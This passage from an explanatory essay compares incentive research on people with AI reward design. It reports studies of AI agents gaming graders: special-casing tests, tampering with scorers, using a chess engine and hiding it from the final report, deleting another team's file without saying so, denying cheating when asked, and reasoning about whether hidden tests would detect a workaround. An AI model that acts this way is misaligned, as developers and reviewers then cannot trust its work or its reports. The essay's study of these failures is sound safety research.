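Inoculation prompting, which means describing the cheating as acceptable in the training instructions, also helped. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour did not spread. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent earns a high reward for special-casing the tests. Training has then reinforced disobeying an instruction. If the developer had asked the agent to pass the tests by any means, the same code would have earned the same reward for following instructions. The effect of a reward therefore depends partly on how the model understands what it was rewarded for.

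Højmark and colleagues describe permission to cheat during training as only a partial solution, and cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Permission also leaves the developer with an agent that knows how to cheat and has done so often, at least in training.

Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Learning to cheat on tests seems to have made the model respond more to graders in general, including on harmless questions of coding style. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

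### Cheating rates in released models

Publicly available models also cheat, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging each model's rate over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

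OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. Small differences among the lowest rates may mean little, because a model that makes five attempts at each scenario and cheats in only one attempt overall averages 0.8 per cent.

The tracker doesn't show whether the models with low cheating rates were trained on steps and those with high rates on outcomes. The models differ in size, original training data, safety training and the mix of rewards they received, and their developers publish only part of this information. Cheating rates can also differ greatly between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. To isolate the effect of the training signal, researchers would have to train the same model several times and change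 only the rewards, as Zhao and colleagues did with their video editors.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The US standards agency NIST warns that its counts reflect what its detection tool found and should not be read as absolute claims about any model.

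### Gaming or an unclear instruction

Some of what researchers count as cheating may be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, November 2026) repeated an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong chess program. Astra was told that the test would measure "your ability to play chess", but it could also run a chess engine on the computer. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

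Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability, so Hoang linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition that required the judgements and decisions to come from the model's own thinking. In each of five games, Astra read the definition at the start, didn't use the engine, and lost.

Five games are too few to show that the behaviour had disappeared, because a model that used the engine in 45 per cent of games would still have about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it in all five. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck, so the definition mattered.

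A smaller pilot from September, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, tested a general agreement about honesty and integrity with no mention of chess engines. Astra used the engine in three of ten games without the agreement and in none of ten with it. If the agreement had no effect, all three of those games would still fall in the group without it about one time in ten. The difference between three games in ten here and 20 in 20 in Hoang's test also shows how much the rate can vary with the set-up.

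The chess results suggest that Astra's engine use was at least partly a misunderstanding, which a clearer instruction could fix. They don't show why Astra obeyed the definition. A model that aimed to follow the instructions would avoid using the engine, but so would a reward-seeking model that took the definition as a sign of how the grader would score the game.

Clear instructions also do not always prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes involved it, usually because the model had looked up a published solution or found the answer in the test's files. Listing forbidden actions and warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

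Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest instructions, which were hard to misunderstand. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more often when told not to, but each had only 23 attempts under each set of instructions, so some of those increases could be due to chance. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that models sometimes ignore a ban on cheating even while mentioning it in their written reasoning.

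## Which human findings carry over to capable AI agents

Students with a target of nine words claimed words they hadn't made, and AI models with hacking challenges to pass looked up the answers. The behaviour is similar, but the causes may differ, and the case for using research on people as a guide to AI training depends on the causes:

1. A finding about people depends on a particular mechanism. Teachers on test-score pay drill for the exam, for example, because the exam measures only part of their work.
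2. The same mechanism operates when developers train an AI system.
3. The finding therefore holds for AI training too.

Either premise can be false. Researchers often don't know which mechanism produced a result. Process goals in darts, for example, may help by directing attention, or just by passing on a coach's advice. And some mechanisms in people have no counterpart in AI training. The conclusion could still be true then, but the human experiments would not support it.

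### Distortion

The finding about distortion carries over most easily. In Baker's formula, φ depends on what each activity is worth and how much it adds to the score, so it is the same whether a teacher or a program does the work. AI systems should therefore drift, as people do, towards activities that a measure rewards more than they are worth.

The human evidence is a poor guide to how far AI agents will drift from their intended task. Teachers in Pakistan whose pay depended on test scores spent very little lesson time on test preparation, perhaps because they cared about the rest of their job. Only habits from earlier training restrain an AI agent, and further training weakens any habit that lowers the score.

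Adding up step scores can also distort the assessment of a job. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) gives the example of a job with 100 steps, each done correctly 99 per cent of the time. The average total is 99 out of 100, but the chance that every step is right is only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). If one bad step ruins the job, the total makes the work look much better than it is.

A formula in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets each step's reward to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects the chance that the whole chain is correct. The rewards are also never positive, so an agent can't raise its total by adding harmless extra steps.

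### Tracing a failure to its cause

Credit assignment also carries over, because it is a problem about evidence. Emadi uses one model for production lines and AI reasoning, since both may have to trace a bad result to one of many earlier steps. Each later step blurs the evidence a little more. In simplified form, the number of steps back from the end that final results can reliably judge is

critical horizon = ln(*n*Δ²) ÷ ln(1/η)

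Here *n* is the number of attempts, Δ² measures how clearly a good step initially differs from a bad one, and η is the share of that signal that survives each later step. For a 50-stage semiconductor line with 10,000 test wafers, a Δ² of 0.2 and an η of 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one checkpoint along the way. If η is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 stages and a final test is enough.

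With the factory's values of Δ² and η, a thousand attempts by a coding agent would reach back about 33 steps, too few for a 40-step repair. Each doubling of the attempts adds only about four steps. Nobody has measured these values for coding agents, so the example shows only how slowly extra attempts help. They help even less if the agent tends to fail the same way each time. If results from the same starting point have a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts from that point is worth at most ten independent ones.

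This seems to contradict Jia and colleagues, who found that learning from outcomes is not inherently much harder than learning from steps, provided the data cover the relevant situations well. But in Emadi's model, the amount of data needed for that coverage grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Not knowing what works

The pupils in Mumbai and Pune may have ignored the test reward because they didn't know how to raise their scores. The closest parallel in AI training is an agent that succeeds so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from.

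*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied this case with a small language model that had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one arm. On stars with ten arms of ten points each, the model never succeeded, and training on final answers taught it nothing. Two methods that score individual steps also failed, because they score each step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success, and that chance stayed at zero.

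The researchers then used stronger models to estimate the value of each step. This produced usable step scores at least half of the time, but the model still didn't learn, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters. Adding easier stars, with five arms of five points, worked without any change to the training method. The choice of easier task mattered, because after practising on stars with only two arms, the model tended to explore two arms of the larger stars and then guess.

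On stars with three arms of three points, the model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the start of training. Every method worked on these stars, and one of the step-based methods needed fewer rounds of training than outcome rewards alone.

Other experiments fit this pattern. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that rewarding success alone was enough for mazes, which the model could often solve already, but helped little with harder puzzles that it almost never solved. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma describes a coding agent that failed to improve. After 146 training steps, only about 5 per cent of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward was slightly lower than at step 16.

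Once an agent succeeds often enough, step rewards may shorten training without changing its final performance. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Rewarding each useful movement sped up learning, but an agent that got no credit for individual movements performed equally well by the end of training.

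The prediction that feedback on method helps beginners most carries over to AI agents, provided the feedback draws on knowledge of which steps are worth taking. Hirshleifer's pupils benefited from adults' knowledge of which exercises were worth doing. Step scores based on a novice agent's own attempts contain no such knowledge. An expert's step scores would, but Prakash and Buvanesh did not test them.

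The benefit should also fade because an agent doesn't need to know which behaviour leads to success. Paying a pupil for test scores makes her practise only once she has discovered that practice raises them. If an agent succeeds often, training strengthens the behaviour that worked, whether or not the agent could explain why it did.

### Attention, anxiety and impatience

A hard target seemed to hurt novice air traffic controllers because checking their progress used up attention. An agent usually gets its training reward after the attempt is over, so it has no running score to check, but it might still spend effort thinking about how it will be graded. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a test in which such reasoning increased during training while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The increase must have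 displaced other reasoning, but nobody has shown that the model did worse as a result.

Anxiety has no clear counterpart in AI agents either. GRPO compares each attempt with the others, as in a competition, but the model is never shown how an attempt ranked. The finding that students who try to outdo others become anxious is therefore not a reason to avoid GRPO.

The discount factor γ resembles present bias but leads to different behaviour. The boy with present bias refused to practise today but planned to practise next week. Under ordinary discounting at 0.7 a week, he would still refuse today, but he would not plan to practise next week either, because in today's terms the effort would count as 5.6 and the benefit as 4.9. A developer can also set γ to 1, whereas nobody can simply switch off a child's impatience. Frequent rewards may well help an AI system, but because they assist credit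 assignment, not because the system is impatient.

### Crowding out

People who are paid for an activity can become less interested in it once the payment stops. A model does nearly the opposite when training rewards stop, because it keeps its weights and goes on doing what training rewarded.

The parallel between people and AI agents is looser in how the effects of a reward spread. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) put models into four games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed measure or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, and these tricks carried over to other tasks to a limited extent. In several cases, tricks learned through reinforcement learning were more persistent than tricks learned by imitation. Performance on the ordinary task sometimes held steady or improved, so a developer who monitored only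 that performance would have missed the problem.

How a learner understands a reward matters for both children and AI models. Children who received a certificate for drawing lost interest in drawing only if they had expected the certificate. Models that learned to cheat on a task misbehaved less on other work when their instructions had allowed the cheating. But a child losing interest in drawing otherwise has little in common with a model sabotaging other work, so developers can't use the certificate experiments to determine which rewards are safe.

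### Reinforcement without anticipation

A more basic difference affects every finding about incentives. People change their behavior because they expect a reward, whereas a training reward can change an agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't expect it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it and does not automatically become the agent's goal. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. The agent was probably thinking about rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to notice and pick up rubbish, but gives it no particular reason to want the button pressed.

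One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that head for red objects.

People can think of ways to exploit an incentive before they have tried any of them. A teacher who hears about a bonus, for example, can think of altering the answer sheets. Training, however, can strengthen special-casing only after the agent has done it at least once. This gives little protection against simple tricks, because an agent that special-cases once in 10,000 attempts will do it about 100 times in a million. But a scheme that needs three unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would turn up by luck only once in a billion attempts.

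The argument about distortion holds despite Turner's objection because reinforcement can produce the same behaviour as incentives. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), one can often predict which motivations training will favour without working out the exact actions they lead to. An economist's forecast of where effort will go can therefore hold even for an agent that has no interest in reward, provided that the agent tries the relevant actions often enough.

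Other researchers think the objection is too broad. In a reply recorded in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner also limited the essay to certain common training methods, and said that starting from a language model would change things in ways the essay did not analyse. Today's coding agents all start from language models already trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders.

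### Models that think about their grader

A model that works out how its grader behaves and acts on it is much more like a person facing an incentive. It could plan the three-step scheme without first finding it by chance.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. It became more common during the part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities. On an impossible programming task, for example, the model's reasoning considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for the requirements. Metagaming appeared in 62.1 per cent of attempts at this task at the end of that training, and in 58.3 per cent for the released model, which had also had safety training.

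The model's reasoning also depended on the stakes. In one version of a test, the researchers told the model that scoring too high would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its awareness of being tested increased over training in this version, but not in the version where a low score would block release.

Højmark and colleagues give a simpler example. They asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text showed that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model answered 4. They chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often models favor the grader over the instructions. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which hints about reward gained influence relative to direct instructions during training.

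Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's research on its model Claude Fable 5. Weakening the model's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that representing the grader was helping the model score well.

*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether any of this is unusual, on the grounds that any capable language model will consider where its input came from, including the possibility of a grader. That may explain why models notice graders, but not why a model told to give an odd number would side with the grader. The experiments with invented documents are harder to dismiss, because they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader and measured the difference in behaviour.

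Thinking about a grader doesn't always lead to cheating. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments they studied. In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool. These figures leave out anything a model didn't write down.

So some findings that depend on anticipation may apply to current models. A model that expects an inspection may behave better than one that doesn't, and a model that has learned its reviewer's preferences may write to suit them, as employees do. This doesn't make the findings about attention, anxiety and impatience more likely to apply, because a model can predict a grader without having those limits. Models' motives may also not match human ones exactly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that models could pursue several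 aims close to reward, each with different risks.

### Why skill is a weaker argument for results

The case for judging people by results is stronger when they are skilled, because an expert may know better methods than the supervisor. A capable AI agent may know better methods too, but it is also better at finding ways around a test, and a reviewer may no longer be able to follow its work.

Suppose a weak coding agent fixes 30 bugs out of 100 and gets a bad patch past the tests on 5 more, so about 14 per cent of its passing patches are bad. A stronger agent fixes 70 and gets a bad patch past the tests on 25, so about 26 per cent of its passing patches are bad. The stronger agent fixes more bugs, but passing the tests is weaker evidence that any one of its patches is sound.

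Suppose a reviewer allows only patches they understand, which limits the stronger agent to 50 good patches but stops all the bad ones. Judging by tests instead allows 20 more good patches, but also 25 bad ones. If a bad patch does more than 0.8 times as much harm as a good patch does good, the reviewer's method is better. A bad patch probably does less harm than that on a hobby website, but it does far more in a payment system. Prendergast, who argues for giving skilled managers discretion, leaves out this harm by assuming that the company can measure the result properly.

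### Byrnes's objections to process supervision

A reviewer who limits an agent to familiar methods may lose more than 20 patches. Byrnes thinks that strict supervision that ignores results could leave a very advanced AI system unable to do anything important, though he accepts that it would stop training from rewarding harmful actions nobody noticed.

He also says that no human manager supervises this way. An employee who doesn't care about a project still knows that there will be a meeting next week and a performance review in two months. Under result-blind training, the agent has no incentive to care about anything beyond how its next step looks. Byrnes compares the agent to someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that their boss will send them to heaven or hell based on that email alone.

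Three practical objections follow:

- **Missing context.** An agent designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat its steel. To recognise this as the one useful proposal among thousands of similar ones, a reviewer might have to redo much of the project.
- **Hidden uncertainty.** An agent might ask to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule. The reviewer can't tell whether it is really unsure, so training favours requests that look informative to the reviewer over those that would teach the agent something.
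- **Reasons nobody else can follow.** The agent can't learn to act on an insight that the reviewer doesn't share, as with AlphaGo's surprising move.

Farquhar and colleagues partly answer the first and third. Under MONA, an overseer who thinks asking about the bolts will help in a month can approve of it today. The agent can also explain an unfamiliar plan, and the overseer can check the explanation at length or have other AI systems debate it. The agent may therefore learn plans that a person wouldn't have thought of, as long as a person can come to understand why they should work.

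In the discussion below their post, a team member suggested two more changes. Each step could cover perhaps a hundred small actions, so that the overseer judges a meaningful piece of work. The overseer could also see the immediate effect of an action before scoring it. If an agent booking a restaurant clicks on the menu by mistake, the overseer sees the wrong page and can approve of going back. Showing the immediate effect relaxes the strict rule slightly, but a later booking still can't affect the score for the click.

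A coding agent also leaves a better record than most employees. The reviewer can read every file it opened and every command it ran, so missing context is less of a problem. None of this solves the problem of hidden uncertainty, because the agent can still claim to be unsure when it isn't. Byrnes limits his argument to future AI that learns much as a brain does, and says it may not apply to language models. He thinks process-based supervision might not hurt the systems of 2023 and might even help them.

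Some evidence suggests that an agent can do better than its overseer's own first attempt. In the loan experiment, the agent improved under MONA even though it and the overseer started as equals. Judging a step can be easier than thinking of it. But MONA did not prevent a one-step trick in the programming experiment, where the agent sometimes wrote a long list of special cases to match the tests. Farquhar and colleagues had to penalise long programs to remove the advantage of doing this.

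The complaint about human managers is a stronger objection to the analogy than to MONA, because a training method can be useful without resembling human management. But the people in the accountability experiments all expected to face the consequences of their choices, so those experiments are weak evidence about training that ignores later results. They are more relevant to ordinary step scoring, in which later rewards still count, and to models that think about their grader.

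### What to use for the coding agent

The best signal for the agent repairing the booking site depends on the tests and on who is available to review the work.

| Situation | Recommended signal | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tests | Final test results, with temporary help from step rewards if successes are rare | Strong for test results, moderate for the step rewards |
| Weak tests, expert reviewer | The reviewer's judgement of each substantial step, made before the final result is known | Moderate to weak |
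| Weak tests, no expert | No reinforcement learning on this task until one of the two improves | Weak, and mostly theoretical |

Tests are reliable when a patch that passes them is almost certainly good. The main evidence about reliable tests comes from AI systems. DeepSeek's models improved greatly with verified answers, and the office agent in *ThinkingBox* learned from a strict final check to follow a rule about approvals. The human trials add little, although adults paid to lose weight also did well without instructions about method.

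If the agent hardly ever succeeds, the developer should first add easier bugs that need the same kind of search. Once some attempts succeed, step rewards can help, preferably in a form that can't change which behaviour is best. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) proves this property for a method that rewards an agent for reaching situations common in successful attempts. The developer can then phase out the step rewards, as a dart player shifts focus from technique to score.

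With weak tests, such as ones that never check which day was booked, more training on test results makes the problem worse. An expert reviewer can often judge a repair without running tests. As Ought notes, programmers trust an algorithm partly because they can reason about what each line does. The reviewer should grade pieces of work large enough to make sense on their own, such as a diagnosis or a complete edit, and training should reward each piece based only on its own grade. Nobody could read every attempt, so the reviewer can check a random sample. The developer should also keep a thorough set of tests out of training to check whether the patches are improving.

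The closest evidence that process-based supervision improves an AI agent's work is MONA's programming experiment, in which the agent wrote better programs despite earning less measured reward. Lightman and colleagues also found that labelling each step worked better than checking final answers, and they say the main weakness of checking answers is that it accepts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. However, forecasters scored on good habits were slightly less accurate than those scored on results, and the agent trained with Heath's learned overseer rarely finished its task. The evidence would be stronger if someone had trained a coding agent on many expert reviews.

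A redesign meant to keep code easy to maintain for five years may have neither good tests nor a reviewer who can judge it. Training an agent on this task would only teach it to satisfy a poor measure. The developer can still use an agent trained on other work, limit its permissions, and let people decide which changes to accept. Ouchi similarly advises relying on selection and shared aims when managers can measure neither behaviour nor results, but nobody knows how well an AI agent's good habits carry over to work like this.

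Better still, the developer could turn the task into one of the other two cases. Several programmers who hadn't seen the code could each try to add a feature to it. The time they took would give an early measure of how easy the code is to maintain. The measure would be noisy and could be gamed to some extent, but it would be available in days.

### An experiment on beginners and experts

The prediction that step feedback helps beginners most is one of the easiest to test directly. Researchers could make three versions of one coding model, varying only the number of worked repairs in the training data, so that the versions fix about 2, 20 and 60 per cent of the same bugs. Kanfer and Ackerman did something similar when they gave some trainees practice with the rules before the task.

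Each version would then train in three ways:

- on final test results alone
- on test results plus an expert's marks for each step, given without seeing the result
- on test results plus the same marks shuffled between steps at random.

The shuffled marks would show whether any benefit came from the expert's knowledge or just from more varied scores. With five runs of each combination, the experiment would need 45 training runs. The researchers would evaluate every model on thorough tests not used in its training, both early on and after the outcome-only models had stopped improving.

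With eight attempts at each bug, all eight would get the same test result about 85 per cent of the time for the weakest version, 17 per cent for the middle one and 2 per cent for the strongest. If ignorance in people is like sparse reward in training, the expert's marks should help the weakest version a great deal and the strongest hardly at all. An equally large benefit for the strongest version would count against that explanation. It would suggest that the marks were correcting faults in the tests or helping with credit assignment, problems that remain when an agent becomes skilled.

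With little extra work, the reward-seeking test from Højmark and colleagues could be run on the same 45 models. This would also show whether grading a model's steps makes it seek its grader's approval less, or only changes which grader's approval it seeks.
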